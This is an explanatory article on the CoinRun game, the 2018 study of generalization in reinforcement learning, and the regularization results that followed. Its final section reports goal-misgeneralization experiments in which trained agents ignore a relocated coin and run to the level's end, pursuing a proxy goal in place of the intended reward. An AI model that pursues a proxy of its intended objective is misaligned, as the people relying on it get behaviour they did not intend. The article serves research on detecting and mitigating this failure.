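# CoinRun and the paper "Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning"

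## What the paper set out to measure, and how CoinRun works

CoinRun is a platform video game, in the style of *Sonic the Hedgehog*, that OpenAI released in December 2018 as a test for programs that learn by trial and error. A generator builds its levels from random numbers, so researchers can train a program on any number of levels and then test it on levels it was not trained on. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) used the game to measure how much of what such programs learn carries over to new levels, and found that a good deal of it does not. They presented the paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning in June 2019. The game has since also become known because later researchers moved the coin that the player is supposed to collect, and trained programs ran past it to the end of the level.

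### Reinforcement learning in brief

In reinforcement learning an *agent*, which is a program, acts in an environment and receives a number called the *reward*. At each time step the agent gets an observation (here, a picture of the game) and picks an action, and the environment returns the next observation and any reward. One run of this loop from start to finish is an *episode*; in CoinRun that means one attempt at one level. The *policy* is the rule by which the agent picks its actions, usually written $\pi(a \mid s)$, the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected *return*, a sum of future rewards in which later ones count for less:

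$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}$$

Cobbe and colleagues set the discount factor $\gamma$, which lies between 0 and 1, to 0.999 because a very good player needs 50 to 500 steps to finish a CoinRun level. At that setting, the reward for a coin 500 steps away keeps about 61% of its value. At 0.99 it would keep less than 1%, and the agent would have almost no reason to head for the coin.

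In *deep* reinforcement learning, a neural network computes the policy. The CoinRun networks also output a *value function*, which estimates future reward from the current picture. It guides training but does not choose actions. The training algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), runs the current policy for a batch of steps and compares the reward that followed each action with the value function's prediction. It then makes the actions that did better than predicted more probable. PPO also limits how much one batch can change these probabilities, so that a few lucky results do not ruin a policy that was working.

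### Scoring agents on the levels they trained on

Image classifiers are normally tested on images held back from training, but in 2018 most reinforcement learning researchers trained an agent on an Atari game and reported its score on the same game. OpenAI's announcement of CoinRun, *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning*, likens this to testing a classifier on its own training set. A high score may reflect skill at the game, or it may reflect *overfitting*, which means learning details of the training levels that don't help on new ones. Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018), in *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the problem with an algorithm called Brute, which searches for a good sequence of button presses without ever looking at the screen. Brute had at one time beaten the best learning method on 45 of 55 Atari games.

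Several groups took up the problem in 2018, and they differed mainly in what they changed between training and test. CoinRun's direct model was *Gotta Learn Fast*, also from OpenAI, in which Nichol, Pfau and colleagues (2018) trained agents on 47 levels from three Sonic games and tested them on 11 others. They allowed agents a million steps of practice on each test level. Without that practice the agents did poorly, and 47 levels were few to learn from. Zhang and colleagues generated simple grid mazes from random seeds, so they could train on many more. Their best agents reached the maximum training reward with anywhere from 10 to 10,000 training mazes, but rewards on new mazes ranged from bad to good. Agents could even memorize mazes in which the experimenters had decided at random whether each object gave a reward or a penalty. Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues (2018), in *Illuminating Generalization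 in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, wrote level generators for four arcade games and gave the agent a new level in every episode. Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018), in *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, switched Atari games into alternative modes that the original makers had built for human players. An agent trained on standard *Space Invaders* scored 259 points in a mode where the shields slide from side to side, while an agent trained from scratch in that mode scored 754. Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, varied the physics of six control tasks that didn't use images, such as balancing a pole on a cart.

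Cobbe and colleagues introduced CoinRun, a game with an unlimited supply of levels that existing algorithms could nearly master. If an agent fails on new levels of a game that is too hard for it anyway, the failure is weak evidence of overfitting. CoinRun mostly rules out difficulty as the cause, because agents trained on enough levels for long enough learned a nearly perfect policy.

### The rules

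The player's character starts at the far left of the level, and a single coin lies at the far right. Between them are stationary and moving obstacles (saws, chasms, and enemies that pace back and forth) that kill the character on contact. The episode ends when the character dies, when it collects the coin, or after 1,000 steps. The average episode lasts about 100 steps, according to OpenAI. The only reward is a fixed positive one for collecting the coin, so the agent gets no reward for progress and no penalty for dying. The value function therefore effectively estimates the chance of finishing the level, discounted for the time it will take.

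At every step the agent receives a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels, centred on the character. A single image does not show motion, but the right moment to jump depends on the character's current speed. Cobbe and colleagues painted two small squares in the upper left corner of the image to show horizontal and vertical velocity. They also tried giving the agent several recent frames at once, and using a network with memory. Agents learned with all three methods, but they learned fastest with the painted squares and did somewhat worse on new levels with the other two.

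Each level has a difficulty setting of 1, 2 or 3, which the generator picks with equal probability. The setting affects the number of sections in the level, their length and height, and how often obstacles appear. The easy levels help training because even an unskilled agent will reach some coins on them and so have rewards to learn from. A later experiment gives an idea of training without them. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, the paper on OpenAI's later suite of 16 generated games called Procgen, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues trained agents on one hand-picked hard level at a time in eight games, including CoinRun. Random play almost never reached a reward on these levels, and the agents' average score was still zero after 200 million steps.

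### Levels from seeds

*Procedural generation* means that a program creates the levels instead of designers drawing them by hand. The program starts from a *seed*, a number that determines all its random choices, so the same seed always produces the same CoinRun level. There are $2^{32}$ possible seeds, about 4.3 billion.

A training set of $N$ levels is then a list of $N$ seeds, so the experimenter can set $N$ exactly. In the code that Cobbe and colleagues released, one command-line option sets $N$ and another draws a different set of the same size. For the main experiment they used eight sets of between 100 and 16,000 levels, plus a condition with no fixed set, in which every episode used a new random seed. They repeated the experiment five times with newly drawn sets. Every agent trained for 256 million steps, so the conditions differed in the variety of levels but not in the amount of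 training.

The agent without a fixed set met about two million levels, roughly one in 2,000 of the possible seeds. If the other agents played a similar number of episodes, an agent with 100 training levels played each of them some 20,000 times, and an agent with 16,000 levels played each about 125 times. (OpenAI's announcement puts the repeats at "thousands to millions", which does not fit its own figure of two million.)

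### The generalization gap

Let $S_{\text{train}}(N)$ be the percentage of episodes in which an agent trained on $N$ levels gets the coin when it plays those same levels, and $S_{\text{test}}(N)$ the percentage when it plays new ones. The *generalization gap* is the difference:

$$\text{gap}(N) = S_{\text{train}}(N) - S_{\text{test}}(N)$$

An agent that has only memorized its training levels will have a high success rate on those levels and a low one on unseen levels. Cobbe and colleagues estimated each rate from 10,000 episodes, which keeps the sampling error to about half a percentage point.

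The test levels come from the same generator as the training levels, and the agent gets no further training on them. This is stricter than the Sonic benchmark, which allows a million steps of practice on the test levels, and it makes the result easier to interpret because the score depends only on what the agent learned in training. The code doesn't prevent a training level from reappearing in the test, but with 16,000 training levels and 10,000 test episodes, the expected number of repeats is about 0.04.

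To separate good agents from middling ones, Cobbe and colleagues tested only on levels of the highest difficulty, while the training sets contain all three difficulties. The gap they measured between training and test performance therefore reflects both how unfamiliar the test levels are and how hard they are. The agent that got a new level in every episode could not memorize a fixed set, but it still did about 14 points worse on the test levels than in training with the smaller of the paper's two main networks, and about 3 points worse with the larger. Most of that difference must come from difficulty. This problem doesn't affect comparisons between agents on the same test, but the raw size of a gap overstates the overfitting.

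### The coin that never moves

An *in-distribution* test uses new levels from the generator that made the training levels, while an *out-of-distribution* test uses levels from a modified generator. *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) makes the same distinction, calling failure on new data from the same distribution "overfitting" and the challenge of a target domain with different statistics "domain shift". An agent can pass the first kind of test and fail the second. In a version of *Frogger*, Justesen and colleagues trained agents that won 57% of new generated levels at the highest difficulty but none of the five human-designed levels. They describe this as overfitting on a higher level, to the generator's distribution. Packer and colleagues ran both kinds of test on their control tasks and also found the out-of-distribution tests harder.

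All the CoinRun tests in the 2018 paper are in-distribution, so whatever the generator holds constant in training is also constant in the test. The generator always puts the coin at the far right of the level. One agent could learn to head for the coin, while another could learn to head for the right-hand end, avoiding obstacles and ignoring the coin. Both would finish in the same place and collect the same reward on every level the generator can produce. Training therefore doesn't favor the first agent over the second, and the test score can't distinguish them, even if the success rate is 100% and the gap between training and test is zero. More training levels would not help, because the coin is at the right-hand end of those too.

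"Reach the end" is in this sense a *proxy goal*: it earns the same reward as the intended goal during training but can lead to different behavior elsewhere. Agents can also easily find it by chance. For the Procgen paper, Cobbe and colleagues trained agents with the image blanked out to measure how well an agent could score without seeing anything. In CoinRun these agents scored 5 out of 10, which means they got the coin on about half the levels without being able to look for it. On the hard setting, blind agents earned a larger share of the maximum score in CoinRun than in any other game in the suite.

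CoinRun grew out of earlier work with Sonic games, in which Nichol and colleagues rewarded agents directly for moving right. CoinRun rewards only collecting the coin, but the coin sits where an agent that keeps moving right will run into it. This doesn't undermine the paper's purpose, because memorization shows up as a gap in performance between training levels and new ones wherever the coin is. The paper also includes a harder variant, CoinRun-Platforms, which scatters several coins at random across the level, so running right is not enough.

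### Two versions of the game

OpenAI's *Procgen Benchmark*, which announced a suite of 16 games on 3 December 2019, says OpenAI expanded beyond CoinRun because a single game was probably not representative of the challenges agents face. CoinRun became the first game in the suite, with the same goal and layout but without the painted velocity squares. Cobbe and colleagues consider the new version significantly more difficult. The standard way of running experiments also changed, so scores from the two versions are not comparable.

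| | CoinRun (2018) | CoinRun in Procgen (2019) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Velocity painted into the image | Yes | No |
| Difficulty | 1, 2 or 3 for each level | "Easy" or "hard" for the whole set of levels |
| Usual training set for comparing methods | 500 levels | 500 levels (hard), 200 (easy) |
| Usual length of training | 256 million steps | 200 million steps (hard), 25 million (easy) |
| Test levels | Highest difficulty only | Full range of the chosen setting |
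| Score | Percentage of levels solved | Average reward, with 10 for the coin |

Later studies use either the 2018 game or the Procgen version. The best-known experiments that move the coin used the Procgen version, while a study that inspected a trained network in detail used the 2018 game, including its velocity squares.

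## Experiments on training levels, networks and regularization

### CoinRun scores by number of levels

In their main experiment, Cobbe and colleagues trained two networks on each of eight fixed sets of levels and on an unbounded supply of levels. Nature-CNN, a common choice for Atari games, has three convolutional layers, which scan the image for local patterns. IMPALA-CNN is deeper and consists of residual blocks, which add their output to their input. The table gives the percentage of levels solved, averaged over five repeats, and the generalization gap in percentage points.

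| Training levels | Nature-CNN: training | Nature-CNN: new | Gap | IMPALA-CNN: training | IMPALA-CNN: new | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 99.45 | 66.79 | 32.66 | 99.39 | 66.58 | 32.81 |
| 500 | 97.85 | 70.54 | 27.31 | 99.16 | 80.25 | 18.91 |
| 2,000 | 92.65 | 75.60 | 17.05 | 97.82 | 90.92 | 6.90 |
| 4,000 | 90.18 | 78.35 | 11.83 | 97.70 | 95.87 | 1.83 |
| 16,000 | 89.24 | 87.58 | 1.66 | 98.04 | 97.77 | 0.27 |
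| Unbounded | 90.87 | 90.04 | 0.83 | 98.11 | 98.29 | −0.18 |

With 100 training levels, about twice as many as the Sonic benchmark offers, both kinds of agent solved nearly every level they had trained on and failed on a third of the new ones. The gap between training and test scores shrinks as the training set grows, but for Nature-CNN this is partly because the agents do worse on their training levels. Between 500 and 16,000 levels, its gap falls by 25.65 points, and the lower training score accounts for 8.61 of them. An agent that failed every level would have no gap, so the score on new levels is safer to compare.

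Cobbe and colleagues report that Nature-CNN overfits substantially when trained on fewer than 4,000 levels and noticeably even at 16,000. IMPALA-CNN's gap between training and test performance at 16,000 levels is smaller than the spread between repeated runs, so how many levels are enough depends on the network as well as the game.

The unbounded agents have no fixed set of levels to memorize, so a large difference between their training and test scores would mean that the test levels are harder. The differences are 0.83 and −0.18 points, about what chance variation between repeats would produce. These final scores therefore do not support a penalty of 14 points (or 3, for the deeper network) for harder test levels, and difficulty can explain at most about one point of the gaps in the table.

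### How many levels other games need

Cobbe and colleagues repeated the experiment in two games that require memory. They added an LSTM to IMPALA-CNN so that the network could carry information from one step to the next. In CoinRun-Platforms, the variant with randomly scattered coins, each coin is worth 1 point and collecting all of them earns 9 more. The agent has to explore and sometimes backtrack. After 2 billion training steps, agents trained on 100 levels averaged 14.04 points on those levels and 2.22 on new ones. With 6,400 training levels, the two averages were nearly equal, at 11.71 and 11.38.

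The training score in Platforms first falls, to 10.36 at 1,600 levels, and then rises to about 16 with unbounded levels. In image classification, by contrast, a larger training set usually makes the training score worse. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the rise to the mix of easy and hard levels. They argue that with enough variety, the skills an agent learns on some training levels help it on others. The Nature-CNN scores for CoinRun show a weaker version of this pattern. The Platforms scores understate what the agents could eventually achieve, because with unbounded levels training took about 6 billion steps to level off, at around 20 points.

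Agents need far more levels to generalize in RandomMazes than in CoinRun. The mazes measure from 3 to 25 cells on a side, and the agent sees only the 9-by-9 patch around it. IMPALA-CNN closed the generalization gap in CoinRun with 16,000 training levels, but agents trained on 16,000 mazes solved 99.19% of those mazes and 87.49% of new ones. The gap fell below one point at 64,000 mazes and disappeared at 128,000. It's hard to say how much of the difference between the games is due to the mazes, because the maze agents also used a different network. Cobbe and colleagues left open whether an LSTM suits these tasks.

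Cobbe and colleagues later extended the comparison to the 16 games of the Procgen suite. They trained agents on 100 to 100,000 levels of each game and found strong overfitting to small training sets in almost all of them. Agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test scores. In many of the games, the training score rose once the set was large enough, as it had in CoinRun. The researchers also imitated the usual Atari setup by giving agents the levels in a fixed order and ending the episode when they failed. Agents became competent at the first several levels but rarely got past the 20th. When the researchers shuffled the order, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing that worked on levels in general.

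*Stack more levels* (2026) reports a similar sweep in Mario, with up to 50,000 training levels and 1,000 held-out ones. "Runner" agents won 9.1% of new levels after training on 100 levels and 64.8% after training on 50,000, while "collector" agents went from 20.2% to 85.5%. "Killer" agents, which seek out enemies, peaked at 82.3% with 10,000 levels and dropped to 68.0% with 50,000. This may be because every agent trained for the same total number of steps, so more levels meant less practice on each, and fighting enemies may take more practice than running. Cobbe and colleagues also fixed the number of steps, but in CoinRun the score on new levels kept rising.

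### Depth, size and misleading cues

Cobbe and colleagues stated in 2018 that IMPALA-CNN beat Nature-CNN on new levels for every training set, but their table shows a tie at 100 levels. The deeper network leads by almost 10 points at 500 levels and by more than 17 at 4,000, so its advantage appears only when the training set has some variety. A larger version, with five residual blocks instead of three and twice as many channels per layer, did better still, though they saw diminishing returns beyond that.

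Nature-CNN has about 600,000 parameters and IMPALA-CNN about 622,000, according to *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2019), so size is unlikely to explain why IMPALA-CNN generalizes better. Song, Jiang and colleagues looked for the difference in how networks treat misleading visual cues. In Sonic, agents relied heavily on the scoreboard and timer in the corner, which change as the player advances. An agent that saw only the scoreboard could still learn to score well on the training levels. Covering the scoreboard during training raised average reward on new levels from 1,052 to 1,141 for Nature-CNN and from 1,130 to 1,250 for IMPALA-CNN.

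Song and colleagues describe what the agent sees as

$$\phi_\theta(s) = h\big(f(s),\, g_\theta(s)\big)$$

where $s$ is the true state of the game, $f$ produces features that mean the same thing on every level, $g_\theta$ produces features specific to level $\theta$, and $h$ combines the two into an image. An agent can earn full reward in training by relying on $g_\theta$, and will then fail on a new level. To measure how easily networks do this, they showed them only the $g_\theta$ part of a simple control task, which leaves nothing to learn except the individual levels. Nature-CNN could memorize 30 levels but not 50. IMPALA-CNN managed 2 but not 5, and its larger version could not manage even 2. Song and colleagues suggest that residual blocks steer training away from level-specific solutions, an effect they call *implicit regularization*.

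This doesn't fully explain the CoinRun results. IMPALA-CNN solved over 99% of its training levels when it had 100, so whatever limited it in the artificial task did not stop it from fitting a small CoinRun set. Network size alone doesn't predict generalization either. Song and colleagues trained 16 networks on 100 CoinRun levels, most of them large image classifiers. Nearly all got the maximum reward of 10 in training, but scores on new levels ranged from 2.5 to 6.5. ResNets with 50, 101 and 152 layers scored 5.5, 5.0 and 5.5 on new levels.

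Within one architecture, more capacity does seem to help. In the Procgen paper, Cobbe and colleagues doubled and quadrupled the number of channels in IMPALA-CNN, which multiplies the parameters by about 4 and 16. The larger agents learned faster and did better on new levels. Nature-CNN almost completely failed to train on these games, so its low scores there mostly reflect a failure to learn and should not count as evidence of overfitting.

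### Remedies on 500 levels

Several methods for reducing overfitting are standard in image classification, but few people in reinforcement learning used them in 2018. Cobbe and colleagues tried them with IMPALA-CNN on a fixed set of 500 CoinRun levels. They also invited other researchers to train on the same 500 levels so that results would be comparable.

An L2 penalty adds the sum of the squared network weights to the quantity that training minimizes. With learning rate $\alpha$, penalty $\lambda$ and original loss $L$, each update becomes

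$$\theta \leftarrow (1 - \alpha\lambda)\,\theta - \alpha \nabla L(\theta)$$

so every weight shrinks a little unless the data keep pushing it back up. Dropout switches off a random fraction of the network's units during training, which discourages the network from depending on any one of them. Both reduced the gap, the L2 penalty by more. The best settings were a penalty of $10^{-4}$ and a dropout rate of 10%.

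For data augmentation, Cobbe and colleagues covered random rectangles of each image with random colors, so the agent could not rely on any one patch of the screen. They also tried batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside the network using the average and spread of the current batch of data. This adds some noise during training because the batches differ. Both methods clearly improved scores on new levels.

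The largest gains came from making the agent's behavior more random. One experiment replaced the agent's chosen action with a random one some fraction of the time. Another raised the *entropy bonus*, a term in PPO that rewards the policy for spreading its probability over several actions. The two methods helped about equally. However, these agents trained for 512 million steps, twice as long as those with the L2 penalty, so the ranking of remedies is less certain. All runs used the same 500 levels, so the spread between runs doesn't reflect how the results would vary with a different 500.

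Combining augmentation, batch normalization and the L2 penalty worked only slightly better than the best of them alone. Cobbe and colleagues suggested that the three may address similar causes of poor generalization. They had little success combining random actions or a high entropy bonus with the other methods, and did not know why.

*Generalization in Reinforcement Learning with Selective Noise Injection and Information Bottleneck* (Igl, Ciosek and colleagues, 2019) offered a reason why noisy methods such as dropout and batch normalization might combine badly. Unlike an image classifier, a reinforcement learning agent collects its own training data, so noise in the network can make the character jump into a saw and end the episode before the agent learns what lay beyond. Noise also disturbs the value function's predictions, which PPO uses to judge each action. PPO weights each action by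 the ratio of its probability under the updated policy to its probability when the agent took it, and this ratio becomes erratic if the noise differs between the two calculations.

Their fix, *selective noise injection*, turns the noise off wherever it does not serve regularization. If $\mathcal{G}(\pi^r, \pi, V)$ is the update computed from the policy that collects the data, the policy being trained and the value function, and a bar means "with noise off", then the new update is

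$$\lambda\,\mathcal{G}(\bar\pi^r, \bar\pi, \bar V) + (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{G}(\bar\pi^r, \pi, \bar V)$$

Here $\lambda$ is a mixing weight between 0 and 1. The agent always plays without the noise, and only the second term adds noise to the policy being trained. Igl and colleagues combined this with an *information bottleneck*, which penalizes the network for passing on more detail about the image than choosing an action requires.

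Igl and colleagues tested these ideas on the same 500 CoinRun levels. Every agent had the L2 penalty and data augmentation. Adding batch normalization, which gives the best combination from the 2018 paper, produced the worst result. Leaving it out already beat the earlier record, and the information bottleneck with selective noise did better still. The two papers are consistent because the 2018 paper compared all three methods together with each one alone, while Igl and colleagues compared three with two. Their account doesn't explain why random actions, which also kill the character early, helped more than anything else in the 2018 paper.

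### Why acting at random can help

Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, attribute the difficulty to the agent's uncertainty about new levels. In most of these games the screen shows everything needed to choose well. But an agent trained on a few hundred levels cannot be sure how to read a new screen, because several interpretations may fit everything it has seen. For this agent, the new level is like a game with hidden information, where the best strategy is often to try something and change course if it fails. Ordinary training gives the agent no reason to learn this strategy, because it can learn exactly what to do on the training levels.

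Their demonstration uses pictures of clothing. An agent guesses a picture's label, loses a point for each wrong guess, and keeps guessing until it is right. A standard learning algorithm produced an agent that, when wrong about a new picture, repeated the same wrong guess indefinitely. Suppose the agent has no memory and guesses label $y$ with probability $\pi_y$ each time. If $y$ is correct, it will need $1/\pi_y$ guesses on average. When the agent's evidence gives label $y$ a probability $p_y$, the expected number of guesses is

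$$\sum_y \frac{p_y}{\pi_y}, \quad \text{which is smallest when } \pi_y \propto \sqrt{p_y}$$

If one label has an 80% chance of being correct and the other 20%, the best memoryless agent guesses the likelier label two-thirds of the time and needs 1.8 guesses on average. An agent that remembers its wrong guesses needs 1.2. An agent that always guesses the likelier label never finishes in 20% of cases.

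The character in CoinRun may similarly get stuck at an unfamiliar obstacle. If the agent always responds to that image in the same way, the character will stand there until time runs out, and a random jump might free it. But random actions also expose the agent to situations it would not otherwise meet in training, which could produce the same gain. The 2018 experiments don't separate the two explanations.

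More recent evidence suggests that randomness at test time plays at least some role. In *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, Keshari (2026) tested the same trained networks twice, once drawing actions at random from the policy's probabilities and once always taking the most probable action. On new CoinRun levels, the first method averaged 5.72 points out of 10 and the second 3.57, which is statistically indistinguishable from the 3.28 earned by pressing buttons at random. These agents had trained for only 8 million steps, so their policies were still quite random. In *FruitBot*, however, taking the most probable action was better in all six runs.

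The right amount of randomness depends on how unsure the agent is, so Ghosh and colleagues don't recommend random actions as a general cure. They prove that adding noise without regard to this uncertainty can do arbitrarily badly. Their method trains four policies on overlapping samples of the training levels, penalizes disagreement between them, and leaves a chance of taking any action that at least one policy favors. With 200 training levels, it beat PPO on new levels in three of four Procgen games and matched it in the fourth. They did not test it on CoinRun.

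### CoinRun and Procgen in 2025 and 2026

Many researchers now use Procgen's "easy" setting, with 200 training levels and 25 million steps. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that this takes about 3 hours on a graphics processor for each game, against 24 for the hard setting. To average across games, they rescale each score $R$ as

$$R_{\text{norm}} = \frac{R - R_{\min}}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}}$$

where $R_{\min}$ is what an agent trained without seeing the screen achieves and $R_{\max}$ is roughly the best possible score. In CoinRun these are 5 and 10.

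New levels are still hard under this protocol. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 0.40 on new levels for its method, against 0.33 for the original PPO baseline. Both are well below 1, but part of the shortfall comes from games that agents can't yet play well even on familiar levels, so it doesn't measure the gap between familiar and new levels. Keshari's results on *Heist*, a game of keys and locks, show the difficulty more clearly. After 8 million steps, agents did no better than random play on new levels. Training for 25 million steps raised their score on the training levels to 6.94, compared with 3.54 for random play, but did not improve their score on new ones.

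Published gaps are also harder to compare than they look. Keshari checked the code behind twelve Procgen projects and found that all eleven that test on held-out levels sample their PPO-style agents' actions at random. Nine of the eleven don't set this explicitly when testing. Six report a running average collected during training, which mixes results from several versions of the agent. Keshari doesn't claim that any published result is wrong, but recommends stating the method and reporting random play's score alongside the gap.

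Researchers have also used CoinRun to study somewhat different questions. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) uses recorded play from 200 levels of CoinRun and other Procgen games to train a *world model*, a network that predicts how the game responds to actions, and then tests on unseen levels. *ARROW* (Alyahya, Al Siyabi and colleagues, 2026) turns CoinRun into a sequence of six tasks, including versions without backgrounds and with monochrome graphics, to study whether an agent forgets earlier versions as it learns later ones.

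Moulin, Francois-Lavet and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging weights signals*, tried to predict how well an agent generalizes without testing it on new levels. They trained 3,000 CoinRun agents on 20 levels each, tested every agent on 500 new levels, and trained a separate network to predict the result from the agent's weights. Predictions from simple statistics, such as the variance of the weights in each layer, had a correlation of 0.568 with the true scores, which accounts for about a third of the variation. Predictions from the raw weights had a correlation of 0.423. Agents trained with the predicted score added to PPO's objective did better on new levels on average. However, the 3,000 agents had trained for only 150,000 steps, less than a thousandth of the training in the 2018 experiments, and the network predicted their reward on new levels rather than the difference between their rewards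 on old and new levels. It may therefore have learned mainly to recognize which agents had begun to play competently at all.

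## Experiments that move the coin

Except in CoinRun-Platforms, which scatters its coins, the experiments described above all left the coin at the right-hand end of the level. In 2021, Langosco, Koch and colleagues, who had met through AI Safety Camp, a part-time research program, trained agents in the usual way and then moved the coin. They published the results in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They used the Procgen version of the game on its hard setting, with PPO and a network based on IMPALA-CNN, and trained the agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels. That is at least ten times as many levels as Procgen agents need to close the gap between training and test scores, so ordinary overfitting is unlikely to explain how the agents behaved once the coin moved.

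For the test, the researchers put the coin in a random place the character could reach. The agents still got past enemies and obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Agents from different training runs behaved the same way.

### Goal misgeneralization

An agent can fail in a changed environment because it loses its skill, for example when it walks into a saw or gets stuck. Langosco and colleagues call this a failure of *capability generalization*. They call it *goal misgeneralization* when the agent gets little reward because it "continues to act capably yet appears to optimize a different reward". The reward function used in training, $R$, is the *intended objective*, and the one the agent appears to optimize, $R'$, is its *behavioral objective*. In CoinRun, $R$ rewards touching the coin, and $R'$ would reward moving right.

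To make "appears to optimize" precise, they compare two explanations of the path $\tau$ that an agent takes. One treats it as a goal-directed agent with some reward function $R$, and the other as a "device" $d$ that follows a fixed rule:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p_{\text{dev}}(\tau \mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d)$$

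Here the $\eta$ terms represent how plausible each goal or rule is beforehand. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if its reward in the new environment is low and $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ on average. The researchers tested this definition on artificial paths in a small grid world. Paths that led efficiently to the wrong square had a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed, compared with 6.7% for the paths of a policy that got lost. The sums quickly become intractable in larger environments, so for CoinRun the researchers diagnosed goal misgeneralization by watching what the agents do.

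The 2021 preprint called the problem "objective robustness failure". Rohin Shah of DeepMind proposed the current name, "goal misgeneralization". *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gave a stricter definition that also covers systems trained without reinforcement learning. Under this definition, the system must be able to achieve the intended goal in the new setting, perhaps after a little extra training. Otherwise, the failure counts as one of capability.

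Langosco and colleagues give two necessary conditions for goal misgeneralization. The training environment must be varied enough for the agent to learn robust skills, because an agent that has memorized sequences of actions will just fail in the test. There must also be a proxy goal that leads to different behavior from the intended goal in the test. The variety that Cobbe and colleagues recommended to reduce overfitting therefore helps make goal misgeneralization possible.

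The two conditions don't guarantee the failure, since an agent could still learn to go for the coin. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a proxy instead when it rests on simpler features or comes up more often than the real reward. A later maze experiment in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) fits this expectation. The agent had to find cheese, which lay in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and anywhere in the maze in the rest. It first learned to drift up and left, then to head firmly for the corner region, and only later to go straight to the cheese.

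### Training with some random coins

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in varying percentages of the training levels. When the coin was random in 2% of levels, or about 2,000 out of 100,000, agents ran past it far less often. Larger percentages reduced this further. The team didn't test any percentage between 0 and 2%, so the smallest one that works is unknown.

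Shah and colleagues replicated the original result with a different training algorithm and a network with memory, averaging over ten runs. They then varied how far the coin could be from the end of the level. Agents trained with coins spread over the last 20% of the level learned to collect coins anywhere. The 2% experiment instead moved the coin in few levels but could put it anywhere. In both cases, agents did worse in some training levels if they ran past the coin, and they applied what they learned there to coins in unfamiliar places.

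### Coins collected by accident

An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it often, so the raw score on levels with moved coins is misleading. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent on 100,000 levels with the coin at the end and tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. The agent got the coin 59.13% of the time. A simple script that switched at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving down and right got it almost as often, 55.50% of the time.

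With that many test levels, the difference of 3.63 points is probably not due to chance. However, the agent avoids monsters and lava, so it survives to run into more coins. Armstrong and colleagues think this plausibly explains the whole difference. In one of their examples, the agent keeps jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin is visible behind it.

A better control is to hide the coin and see how often the trained agent passes through its position anyway. Shah and colleagues found that their agent earned nearly identical rewards with the coin visible and invisible. Langosco and colleagues used a similar baseline, but their agents missed the coin less often than expected from it, even when the coin was never placed randomly in training. The coin may therefore have had some influence on where those agents went. The two groups used different networks and algorithms, which could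 explain the different results. Both concluded that their agents mainly headed for the end of the level.

Armstrong and colleagues also proposed a remedy, an algorithm called ACE. Their agent explored 50 levels with moved coins, without reward, and recorded images from the first 50 steps of each. ACE compared these images with rewarded and unrewarded images from training and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. A person could then look at an image typical of each candidate and choose the correct one. After 100,000 more training steps on the chosen candidate, the agent got 71.70% of the coins. A version that needed no human choice and maximized the average of the two candidates got 65.42%.

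According to the paper's abstract, the agent uses no new reward information in the new environment. But the person's answer is information about what to reward, so 65.42% is the better figure for that claim. Other researchers can't readily check the method, because ACE is proprietary to Aligned AI, Armstrong's company, and the paper doesn't explain how ACE arrives at its candidates. The paper also doesn't report how an agent trained on moved coins with the true reward would score, so it's hard to tell how many of the remaining misses come from the wrong goal and how many from ordinary deaths. Still, the improvement after so little extra training suggests that the agent already had most of the skills for collecting moved coins, as Shah's stricter definition requires.

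### When the telling levels are too rare

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) worked out when a small share of levels with randomly placed coins could be too small. They call a level *distinguishing* if an agent can pursue the proxy goal perfectly and still lose a certain amount of true reward. In CoinRun, this is a level where an agent that runs to the end can miss the coin.

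Let $\alpha$ be the share of distinguishing levels in training, and count a collected coin as 1 and a missed one as 0, ignoring discounting. A skilled policy that always runs right does as well as possible on the other levels and loses at most 1 on each distinguishing level. If $V(\pi)$ is the average return of policy $\pi$ over the training levels, then

$$\max_{\pi'} V(\pi') - V(\pi_{\text{right}}) \le \alpha$$

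Training never finds exactly the best policy. Suppose it can end at any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best. If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, it can end at the run-right policy. For example, if one level in 1,000 has a moved coin, running right lowers the success rate by at most 0.1 percentage points. An agent that still dies on 1% of levels can improve more by jumping better than by learning to go to the coin.

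The theorem shows only that this outcome is possible, because it doesn't account for which policies are easier for a network to learn. The CoinRun experiments show that this omission matters. When the coin is placed randomly in 2% of levels, a policy that misses about 41% of moved coins, as Armstrong's agent did, loses less than one percentage point of overall success. Langosco's agents still mostly learned to go for the coin, so a drop that small can be enough to change what an agent learns.

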